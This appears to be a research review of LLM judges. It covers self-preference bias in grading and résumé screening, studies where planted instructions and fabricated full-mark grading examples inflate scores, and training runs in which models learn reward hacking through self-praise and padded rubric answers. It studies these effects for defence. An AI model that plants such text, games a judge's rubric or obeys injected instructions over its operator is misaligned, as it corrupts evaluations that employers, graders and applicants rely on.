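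Most biases matter mainly when the judge is choosing between closely matched answers. In tests of typed decision models, which output a confidence level with each verdict, the changes reversed 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%. These figures exclude tone and citations on the better answer, which overturned even confident verdicts.

### Measuring self-preference

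Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge's own answer may be the better one. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. The other judges also ranked its answers first overall, so this result alone is not clear evidence of bias.

Ansari and colleagues get around this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge:

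answer rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the judge that wrote the answer

A positive value means that a judge ranks its own answer closer to the top than the other judges do. All eight judges had positive values, although none was shown which model wrote which answer. The values averaged 1.22 places out of a possible seven, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

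The values do not fairly rank the models by bias, because an answer already near the top can rise only a little. Claude Opus 5's win rate implies that the other judges ranked its answers about second on average. Its own judge could therefore raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97.

This measure has no outside standard of quality, and the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so a judge that disagrees with the other seven about its own answer may be right. But at least some of the eight judges must overrate their own answers, because the ranks from 1 to 8 average 4.5 and the ranks the judges gave their own answers average about 3.4.

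A judge can also appear to favor its own answers when it ranks them but not when it scores them. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less, on a scale of 5, than the other judges gave them, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher, probably because it scores every model strictly. Strictness also affects CALM's measure of self-preference, which compares the score a judge gives its own answers with the scores other judges give them. On that measure, the six judges ranged from −17% for ChatGPT to +9% for GPT-4-Turbo, and some of the spread may only reflect how generous each judge is.

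Giving judges a rubric made almost no difference. Without one, the average bias among the eight medical judges was 1.26 places.

### Recognition and familiarity

The best-known explanation for self-preference is that models recognize their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues tested this with summaries of news articles from two collections. They asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which of the two it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using pairs from 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, in a nearly linear relationship.

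Because training can change a model in unintended ways, Panickssery and colleagues also trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of summaries or counting their vowels. These models' self-preference was again about what you would predict from how well they recognized their own text. The researchers take this as support for a causal link but say that the correlation can't prove one.

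Familiarity is the main rival explanation for self-preference. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Wataoka and colleagues attribute self-preference to a general preference for low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it. On this account, a judge can favor its own text without being able to identify the author.

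The difference matters to contestants because if judges respond to authorship, an applicant has to use the same model as the employer to benefit, whereas if they respond to familiarity, a similar model might work, as might a person who has picked up the style. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favored answers from their own company's models by 1.27 places, about as much as they favored their own. That fits the familiarity account, but the average includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show which account is right.

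Experiments with labels show that a judge can favor its own writing without being told who wrote it. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the author of every answer, average self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Labels can still have an effect. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on two summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary falsely labeled as their own, but only with one of the two collections of articles. Llama 2 did not switch. Removing names from submissions therefore does very little for an operator, because the judge responds mostly to the text.

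### Whether the judge's own text is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, in which case the preference is just accuracy. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics, factual and programming questions whose answers can be checked. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models. Chen and colleagues call a judge's choice of its own answer legitimate if that answer is correct and the other is wrong, and harmful if its own answer is wrong and the other is correct.

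Most self-preference in strong models was legitimate. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own. However, when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. The model's overall record looks good because such cases are rare, but a contestant that is right where the judge is wrong will usually still lose.

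Even those cases may not show favoritism. A judge that failed to solve a problem is also badly placed to recognize the solution, and it might choose any wrong answer that looks plausible. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

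A control comparison replaces the judge's own mistake with another model's and keeps the correct or better answer the same. If the judge picks the other model's mistake as often as its own, the cause is difficulty with the question rather than a preference for its own text.

Across 37,448 pairs, this comparison removed about 90% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. On a test of general instructions, Llama 3.1-8B picked its own inferior answers 39% of the time and other models' inferior answers 32% of the time, which leaves 7 points of self-preference. Gemma-2-9B picked its own inferior answers at a similar rate, 44%, but 23 points remained. Larger models tended to retain more self-preference than small ones.

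The evidence for harmful self-preference was weakest on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that experiment and looked only at cases where the judge's own summary was worse than the alternative, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked other models' summaries more often than their own. This weakens the original evidence of a harmful preference, though it doesn't refute the link between recognition and preference.

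Nobody can check whether a summary or essay is correct, so researchers need a substitute. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold judgments" and measures how far a judge's scores for its own answers exceed them. In the data that Roytburg and colleagues reused from that work, the gold judgments were majority votes of three other language models, which may share biases. The best-controlled evidence therefore concerns questions with right answers, which are unlike most of the work that contestants submit.

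The two studies also differ on whether judges do better if they reason at length before deciding. Chen and colleagues found that judges made fewer harmful choices when they did. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter comparison, found no consistent benefit, and some Qwen models favored their own answers more after reasoning.

### Résumés rewritten by the judge's model

Self-preference would affect people most directly in hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people in 24 occupations had written before AI writing tools became common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had several language models write a new one from the rest of the document. Each model then judged its own summary against the human one. It received only the two summaries, in random order, and no job description.

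This design holds the candidate fixed, since both summaries describe the same person. Xu, Li and Jiang limited the effect of length by telling the models to stay within the middle range of human summary lengths, 32 to 84 words. They then used a regression to control for measurable differences in the writing, such as vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé.

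The bias they report is a difference between two probabilities:

bias = P(judge picks its own summary) − P(judge picks the human summary)

A bias of zero means that the judge picks its own summary and the human one equally often, and 100% means that it always picks its own. After the quality controls, the five larger models had biases of 67% to 82%. GPT-4o had the 82% bias, which means it picked its own summary 91% of the time. A judge with a 67% bias picks its own about five times in six. Smaller models had much less bias, with 28% for Mistral-7B and 12% for Llama-3.2-3B, and the smallest had none.

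These figures depend on how well the controls capture quality, and a regression can't measure whether a summary is persuasive or well judged. Xu, Li and Jiang therefore also asked 18 people to compare 30 pairs of summaries each. The three models tested this way tended to choose their own summaries even when the readers preferred the human-written ones. This is better evidence than the regression that the models disagree with people, but the sample is small.

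Comparisons between models gave mixed results. Without quality controls, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 28 points and over Llama-3.3-70B's by 69. GPT-4o favored its own over Llama's by 45 points, but favored DeepSeek's over its own by 39. With the controls, DeepSeek's preference for its own text shrank to between 12 and 16 points, GPT-4o still leaned toward DeepSeek, and Llama had hardly any preference. Relative to the human readers' choices, none of the three had a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's.

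Given this pattern, "self-preference" may be the wrong name for the larger figures. GPT-4o and DeepSeek both judged DeepSeek's summaries better, as one would expect if they were responding to quality or to a shared taste. The strong effect appears only against human text, and the experiment can't show whether judges prefer their own writing or AI writing in general, because no judge compared human summaries with another model's. A general preference is plausible, since Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues found that clinical judges may favor AI-written answers over human ones, mostly because of their length and wording.

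This distinction affects which tool an applicant should use. If judges favor AI writing in general, an applicant gets most of the advantage from any good model and gains little by guessing which one the employer uses. On balance, the evidence supports this explanation.

In a further test, the models only polished the wording of the existing summaries, as many applicants would ask them to. The preference over human text was generally smaller than when models wrote the summaries from scratch, but it persisted in most models and still exceeded 90% in some.

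### From pairwise choices to shortlists

To estimate the effect on hiring, where employers compare different people, Xu, Li and Jiang simulated shortlists. In each run, they took five candidates from one occupation and entered each twice, once with the human-written summary and once with a summary written by the judge's model. The judge picked four finalists from these ten résumés. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations, with three different judges.

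An unbiased judge would pick two résumés of each kind on average. Instead, résumés with the judge's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smallest in agriculture and the automobile trade. If 60% is the relative difference between the two selection rates, the shortlist would average about 2.5 AI versions and 1.5 human ones. If it is a difference in percentage points, like the bias in the pairwise test, the split would be 3.5 to 0.5.

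The simulation shows that the preference carries over from pairs to a ranked list, which wasn't guaranteed. It can't show how much a real applicant would gain. Every candidate in it competes against a copy with identical qualifications, so style has more influence than it would among people whose experience differs. Half the pool uses the judge's model and the other half uses no AI, whereas real applicants use many tools and edit the output. The simulation also leaves out recruiters, who might overrule the judge, and employers, who might adjust their prompts after seeing whom it selects.

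The 23% to 60% figure also leaves out how applicants would respond. If they all used a model the judge favors, there would be no human text left to have an advantage over, and only the smaller, less consistent differences between models would remain. The figure is best read as the gain for applicants who use such a model when only some of the pool does, and as the loss for those who still write for themselves.

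### Two remedies

Xu, Li and Jiang tested two ways to reduce the bias. In the first, they told the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé and to consider only the quality of the content. In the second, the judge and two much smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, decided by majority vote.

| Judge | Bias before | With the instruction | With the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
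| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The paper summarizes these as relative reductions of 17% to 63%, but its figures for Llama with the panel show a 71% reduction. The instruction is free to use, but its effect varies widely between models, so an operator would have to measure it for the judge in use. Even in the best result, the judge has a remaining bias of 23% and picks the AI version about 62% of the time.

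Most of the panel's measured reduction in bias is no more than random voting by the two small models would achieve. If they voted at random, they would agree half the time and decide the result. The other half of the time they would split, and the large model's vote would decide. This would halve the bias, from 82% to 41% in GPT-4o's case. Random voting would also make the panel worse at telling good summaries from bad ones, but the before-and-after comparison covers only bias. An employer would need to know how the panel affected accuracy before adopting it.

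A panel of capable judges avoids that problem. Ansari and colleagues recommend drawing its members from different model families, which should reduce the effect of any one model's preference for its own text. The panel wouldn't protect people who write their own résumés, however, if all its members prefer AI writing to human writing.

For that group, the second ticket that Cohen and colleagues proposed may be more promising, because the employer's edit would give each applicant a version in the style the judge scores higher. The edit would also reduce what the employer can learn from how applicants write, which is a real drawback for jobs that involve writing but a minor one for most others.

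## Experiments on planted instructions

Contestants who plant instructions try to replace the judge's standard rather than exploit its biases. To find out how often this works, researchers have a model judge the same submission with and without text addressed to the judge.

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 tested planted instructions in translations, essays, exam answers, research papers and résumés. Their main results range from a gain of 2.6 percentage points to compliance of about 96%. Much of that variation comes from which models the researchers tested, what they planted and what they counted as success.

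### Two studies of grading

In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School (2026) had models grade 72 student papers and 72 professional research papers on five criteria, for a total score of 0 to 10. The models graded each paper unaltered and in six altered versions, each with a short or long instruction to give full marks inserted at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. The team repeated every combination ten times, for a reported total of about 40,000 gradings. They designed the scoring so that ordinary papers scored near the middle of the scale, which left room for scores to rise.

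On three of the most capable models of the time (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2), the planted text raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten, though some placements raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 percentage points on the longer papers. On GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the planted text raised scores by nearly 20 percentage points.

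Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, finding that planted text raised the score in 56.9% of attempts across five graders. They used 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. Students rarely see exam questions in advance, so the same planted text had to work on every question. The researchers tried hand-written instructions, text that another model wrote and refined using the grader's scores, and a long series of made-up grading examples in which every answer earned full marks.

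The two studies found similar results for Claude models. Opus 4.5 hardly reacted to instructions in the Wharton study, and Sonnet 4.6 raised its score for fewer than 10% of answers when Li and colleagues used hand-written or machine-refined text. In some subjects, the average score Sonnet 4.6 gave fell by 6% to 8% of the scale, so a student who tries this can lose marks. Weaker graders account for much of the high overall average. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, raised its score for every answer when given a hand-written instruction, by an average of 40% to 83% of the scale, depending on the subject.

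The fabricated examples are the more worrying result. They raised Sonnet 4.6's score for 20% to 72% of answers, depending on the subject. They contain no commands, so they are closer to data injection than to instruction injection, and a model that has learned to disregard commands may not treat them as an attack. Operators often put real graded examples in the prompt to show the judge how strict to be, and the fabricated ones resemble them. Wanjura and colleagues tested only plain instructions, so they could not have found this weakness.

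### Paper reviews

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. Each model reviewed every paper as submitted and again with one added instruction, invisible to human readers, asking for a positive review. The main results concern papers that the model had originally rated below 8 out of 10. The strictest measure is the share of these that reached 8 with the instruction added, a rating that would normally mean acceptance.

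Three Gemini models promoted between 63% and 71% of such papers, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 never promoted more than 5%. These rates are for one wording in one position. When the researchers varied the wording on Gemini 3 Flash, the share of promoted papers ranged from 32% to 100%. Varying the position gave a range of 48% to 87%, while repeating the instruction didn't help. A low rate in the main test therefore shows resistance to that particular text, and a stronger instruction might work more often.

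The results on position conflict with those of the Wharton study. Text at the end worked best on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o mini but had little or no effect on Gemini 3 Pro. The papers, prompts and wordings all differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Operators shouldn't assume that any part of a document is safe to leave unchecked.

GPT-4o mini promoted 92% of the 2023 ICLR papers it had rated low but only 26% of those from 2025, although the instruction and the rating scale were the same. The reason is not obvious. Presumably something about the papers or their formatting differed, so a rate measured on one batch of submissions may not hold for the next.

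Li, Xiong and colleagues also report that planted instructions soften the written criticism, even in models whose ratings stay steady. GPT-5.4, for example, listed fewer weaknesses for 30% to 34% of papers. This evidence is weak because each version of a paper got only one review. A model that reviews the same paper twice will sometimes list fewer weaknesses the second time, and adding any sentence, even a harmless one, could have a similar effect. A control with a harmless sentence would have shown whether the instruction itself made the difference.

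### Poor answers against good ones

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, used a framework called RobustJudge to test whether attacks could raise an answer's score and whether they could make it beat another answer, as many competitions require. They collected good reference answers for eight tasks in translation, summarization, programming, reasoning and factual knowledge, and had a model write a deliberately poor answer to each. They applied 15 kinds of attack to the poor answers. In the pairwise tests, the judge saw the two answers in both orders, and an attack succeeded if the judge failed to choose the reference answer.

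The strongest attack, which combines several kinds of planted instruction, succeeded 94.6% of the time in pointwise scoring of translations and 51.1% of the time in pairwise comparison. This fits the earlier evidence that pointwise judges are easier to fool. In a smaller test with one judge, attacks were also less effective with three candidates than with two. But even a 51.1% success rate is bad for the operator, because choosing at random between two answers would select the poor one half the time.

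The pairwise figures have no baseline, so they include every mistake the judge would have made without an attack. On mathematics problems, attacks succeeded 7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 60% of the time against Mistral-7B. Part of that gap may reflect a difference in the models' mathematical ability rather than in their susceptibility to attack.

With that reservation, tasks with clear right answers seem to be safer. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the pairwise success rate was 28% to 31% for reasoning, mathematics and factual knowledge, 70% for summaries of news articles and 74% for summaries of code. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that loose criteria such as fluency and completeness make manipulation harder to distinguish from real quality. Most of the work people submit to automated judges, such as résumés and proposals, has only loose criteria.

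The operator's prompt affects whether an attack succeeds about as much as the model does. The researchers ran one attack on the translation task with three widely used judging prompts. With one prompt, the attack succeeded against Mistral-7B 96% of the time and never against Llama 3.1-8B. With another, it succeeded 49% of the time against Mistral and 73% against Llama. An operator therefore has to test the model and the prompt together, because the resistance of each depends on the other.

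Elaborate attacks did no better than simple ones. Several methods that search for effective text by computation had a negative effect, on average, on the four translation judges after the researchers adjusted for changes in the answer's quality. In the grading study by Li, Filippov and colleagues, machine-refined text was less effective than hand-written text, probably because a score alone doesn't show why an attempt failed. Both studies limited how long the search could run, so neither shows what an attacker with more time could achieve.

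### Alibaba's judging service

Li, Xu and colleagues also tested two versions of PAI Judge, an evaluation service from Alibaba Cloud. It gives each answer several scores from 0 to 10, including an overall score, and users can't see its prompt or defenses. Planted instructions that had worked on other judges barely changed its scores. The researchers don't know whether this is because Alibaba filters such text or for some other reason.

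The scores changed substantially only when the researchers combined a machine-refined answer, which kept its original errors, with long stretches of irrelevant text. As the irrelevant text grew longer, the standard version's overall score varied between about 4 and 8. The "Plus" version's overall score dropped to about 1 at some lengths but was about 8 at another.

This was a single answer, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is. The scores also moved both up and down, so a contestant who submits only once would risk a lower score, while one who sees the scores and can resubmit could keep the best result. Because the added text contained no instructions, a filter that looks for them might well miss it.

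### Instructions in résumés

In the hiring audit whose tests of qualifications appear earlier, Roy and colleagues also planted text in résumés. The text was a demand for a favorable decision, a claim that the employer had approved an exception, or a request that the judge accept weaker evidence than the job required. They placed it at the top, middle or end of the résumé and compared an unprotected prompt with four protected ones, all of which warned the judge that the résumé was untrusted data.

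Three of the four models often complied with the planted instructions when the prompt had no protection. Roy and colleagues report that protection can cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%. That drop can't apply to every model, because Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to comply under one of the strongest protections.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never followed the planted instructions under three of the four protected prompts, including the one that added only the warning. In RobustJudge, the same model was among the most vulnerable, with an average attack success rate of 92%. The warning probably accounts for part of the difference. The way each study measures success may account for more, because RobustJudge counts small changes in a score, whereas the hiring audit counts cases where the judge gives the applicant what the planted text asks for.

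The audit also compared each decision with the judge's stated reasons. Across tests of planted text and of unauthorized requests by the employer's own staff, attacks reversed 93 decisions. All 93 justifications had a new flaw, such as listing a requirement as met when the résumé showed otherwise, compared with only 8 of the 2,098 justifications for unchanged decisions. Graders in the study by Li, Filippov and colleagues often mentioned in their reasoning that they were following new instructions. Successful attacks thus tend to leave traces in the written explanation, at least when the attacker doesn't try to prevent it.

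Failed attacks leave far fewer traces. The strong models in the Wharton study mentioned the planted text in only 1.4% of gradings, and Opus 4.5, which resisted best, did so in 0.1%. An employer who relies on the judge to report cheating will therefore miss nearly all failed attempts.

### What counts as a success

The studies measure success differently. Suppose a judge gives a poor paper 5 out of 10, and 6 after someone plants an instruction in it. Li, Filippov and colleagues would count this as a success because the score rose. Under the strictest measure in the study of paper reviewers, it would fail because 6 is below the threshold of 8. Wanjura and colleagues would record a gain of 10 percentage points. In a yes-or-no hiring decision, the extra point would matter only if it changed the answer.

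RobustJudge would count a success, and might do so even if the score had stayed at 5. Its pointwise measure is

net gain = change in score − change in measured quality

with both on a scale from 0 to 1, and any net gain above zero is a success. If the planted text makes the answer less similar to the reference, measured quality may fall from 0.60 to 0.55. A judge that leaves the score alone then shows a net gain of 0.05. There is some logic to this, since a worse answer deserves a lower score, but the contestant has gained nothing.

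| Study | Submissions | What the study counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanjura and colleagues | Student and research papers | Average change in score | +2.6 points for strong models, nearly +20 for GPT-4o mini |
| Li, Filippov and colleagues | Exam answers and essays | Any rise in score | 56.9% |
| Li, Xiong and colleagues | Papers first rated below 8 | Rating reaches 8 | 5% or less for GPT-5.4, 63–71% for Gemini models |
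| RobustJudge | Deliberately poor translations | Any net gain | 94.6% for the strongest attack |
| Roy and colleagues | Résumés | Compliance with the planted request | About 96% unprotected, below 6% with protection |

The definition explains why attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time in RobustJudge, even though closely related models looked resistant in the Wharton study and the study of paper reviewers. The average net gain on GPT-5 was only 0.12, or about 1.2 points out of ten, so many of these successes must have been small.

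A judge's ordinary strictness also affects the results. Before any attack, GPT-5.4 rated 97% of the NeurIPS papers below 8, while Gemini 3 Flash rated only 44% below 8. Papers that a lenient judge rates below 8 may need only a small increase to reach it. But strictness explains little of the difference between these two models, because they also differ in how often the rating rose at all, which was 7% to 13% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 73% to 74% for Gemini 3 Flash.

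Results still differ between some studies that count the same thing. In one study, GPT-5-mini raised its rating for 10% to 20% of low-rated research papers. In another, hand-written instructions raised its scores for 64% to 99% of exam answers, depending on the subject. The wording of the instructions is one likely reason, given how much it mattered for Gemini 3 Flash. Length may be another, since a planted paragraph is a small part of a research paper but can be longer than a student's whole answer. Neither study tested this directly.

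### Newer and larger models

The study of paper reviewers is the best comparison of model generations because it gave 12 models the same papers and the same instruction. The table shows the range across the three conferences and omits Llama 3.3-70B, which rated at most about 20 papers below 8 at each conference.

| Model | Release | Low-rated papers that reached 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 26–94% |
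| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 12–58% |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 7–8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0–5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 65–71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 63–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63–71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0–8% |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 27–46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 25–68% |

OpenAI's models became much better at resisting planted instructions in less than two years, while Google's lighter models didn't improve at all in almost a year. Newer models therefore aren't always more resistant, and resistance more likely depends on whether the developer trained for it.

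Size matters less than the Wharton study suggests. Wanjura and colleagues warn against using small models as graders, but their only small model was also by far the oldest, so they couldn't separate the effects of size and age. GPT-5.4 mini was at least as resistant as the full GPT-5.4. Within one family of models trained specifically for judging, RobustJudge found an average attack success rate of 77% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 62% for the 13-billion-parameter version, which is some evidence that size helps. Training a model to judge didn't change the average success rate, but successful attacks on those models produced larger gains. Models that reason before they answer had no consistent advantage either.

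### Injection results in system cards

None of the five studies tested a flagship model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI released after March 2026. For newer models, the main evidence comes from system cards, developers' published reports on a model's abilities and safety. The cards report tests of prompt injection against AI agents, which browse the web, write code and use other software on a person's behalf.

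In recent tests, models rarely followed planted instructions. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, range from 2.9% to 3.8% for instructions hidden in material that an agent processes.

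Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Simula objects in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the system card mentions this only beneath a reassuring headline. Both can be true, because a model can lead on one benchmark and do worse than its predecessor on another. The card places Mythos 5 between two earlier models on tests of coding and computer use.

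These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and 100 attempts 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, however often the attacker tries. An agent that can keep resubmitting would probably have a similar advantage over an applicant who sends one résumé.

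Opus 4.5 is also the model that hardly reacted to planted instructions in the Wharton study. The results are compatible because Wanjura and colleagues used simple text that they didn't adapt to the model, while Gray Swan selected its attacks for strength. Tests of judges may therefore make strong models look safer than they would be against a determined contestant.

In other ways, good agent results may overstate how safe a judge is. An agent can usually do its job while ignoring every request on a web page, but a judge has to base its verdict on the submission. The harm is also harder to recognize, because agent tests look for actions the user didn't authorize, and a manipulated judge still does what its operator asked by returning a score, even though the score is wrong. According to TechFeed, the Gray Swan benchmark used for Opus 5 covers coding, tool use and the operation of graphical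 interfaces, none of which is a judging task.

The channel through which the instructions arrive may also differ. OpenAI distinguishes direct injection, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, from indirect injection, in which the instructions are in material that reaches the model through a tool. Injection into a judge's prompt often fits neither description. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, the résumé and the job description arrived in the same user message, so the model couldn't distinguish them by source.

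Some agent results also depend on safeguards outside the model, and an employer who builds a judge may not have those safeguards. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 when it was used as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

The fabricated grading examples are a good test of how far agent results carry over to grading. Sonnet 4.6 ignored most planted orders but often accepted the fake examples. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. If Sonnet 5 improved mainly at recognizing commands, it may still be vulnerable to those examples, and an operator would have to test it on actual grading to find out.

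## Training experiments: models that learn a judge's weaknesses

The planted instructions in the experiments above came from people or from models told to attack. A model in training can find a judge's weaknesses without anyone looking for them.

Training with a judge works in rounds. The model writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring answers more likely. The training runs described here all use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer with the others to the same question:

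advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four equally good answers score 6, 6, 6 and 7, and the last one got its extra point for praising itself. Its advantage is 1.5 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to praise its own answers. The calculation would be the same if the extra point had reflected better work.

For requests without a checkable answer, such as medical advice, developers often write a rubric for each one. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the loss on easier ones. As a hypothetical example, if the correct dose is worth 3 points and three formatting criteria are worth 1 each, an answer with the wrong dose that meets all the formatting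 criteria earns as much as one with the right dose that meets none of them.

### Comparing the judge with a more trusted one

To check whether a model is improving or just exploiting its judge, researchers periodically have a more trusted judge grade the model's answers, and they don't use those scores in training.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded Qwen's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Gao and colleagues had earlier found the same rise and fall with reward models.

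The gap between the two scores proves little by itself, because one judge may be stricter than the other. But a constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. Sonnet's own errors may have changed as the model's style changed, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

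In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and, separately, with GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, and the researchers counted an error only if all three rejected the credit. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited criteria that were errors rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

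The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, when it left a point implicit, and when it included something related that didn't quite match the criterion.

Even an accurate judge can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. When it judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The panel found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good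 answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong.

### Training with a known bias

Wang and colleagues, who wrote the score as a sum of quality, bias and noise, got around the tangle of biases in real judges by adding a single known bias of their own. In their training environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric, and another looks for a single feature and adds a bonus if it finds it:

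reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the model in training was Qwen3-4B. The tasks were following detailed instructions and answering health questions. For each task, the researchers tested four features separately: particular words, a tone of good wishes, self-praise and a fixed layout. The bonus was large compared with the clean score of 0.5 that an answer had to exceed to count as successful.

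They defined the start of exploitation as the point when the reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. Because this point depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent starting point.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell.

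| Task | Feature | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

Without a bonus, training raised the benchmark score from 31.7 to 33.3 for instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 for health. Every model that exploited the bonus ended with a lower score than training without it produced, and four of the six scored lower than they had before training.

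The odds ratio indicates whether the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio of 0.53 means that the odds of self-praise appearing in a successful answer were about half the odds of it appearing in an unsuccessful one. Within each task, exploitation began later for features with lower ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces whatever accompanies successful answers, so features with high ratios become more common. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from six runs, and the features also differed in other ways.

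Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly, becoming at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The layout spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, the model produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the layout spread.

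The model did not exploit the tone bonus on instructions or the layout bonus on health questions. Wang and colleagues think that the model produced the rewarded tone and layout too rarely for the bonuses to reinforce them, and that longer training might have changed the result.

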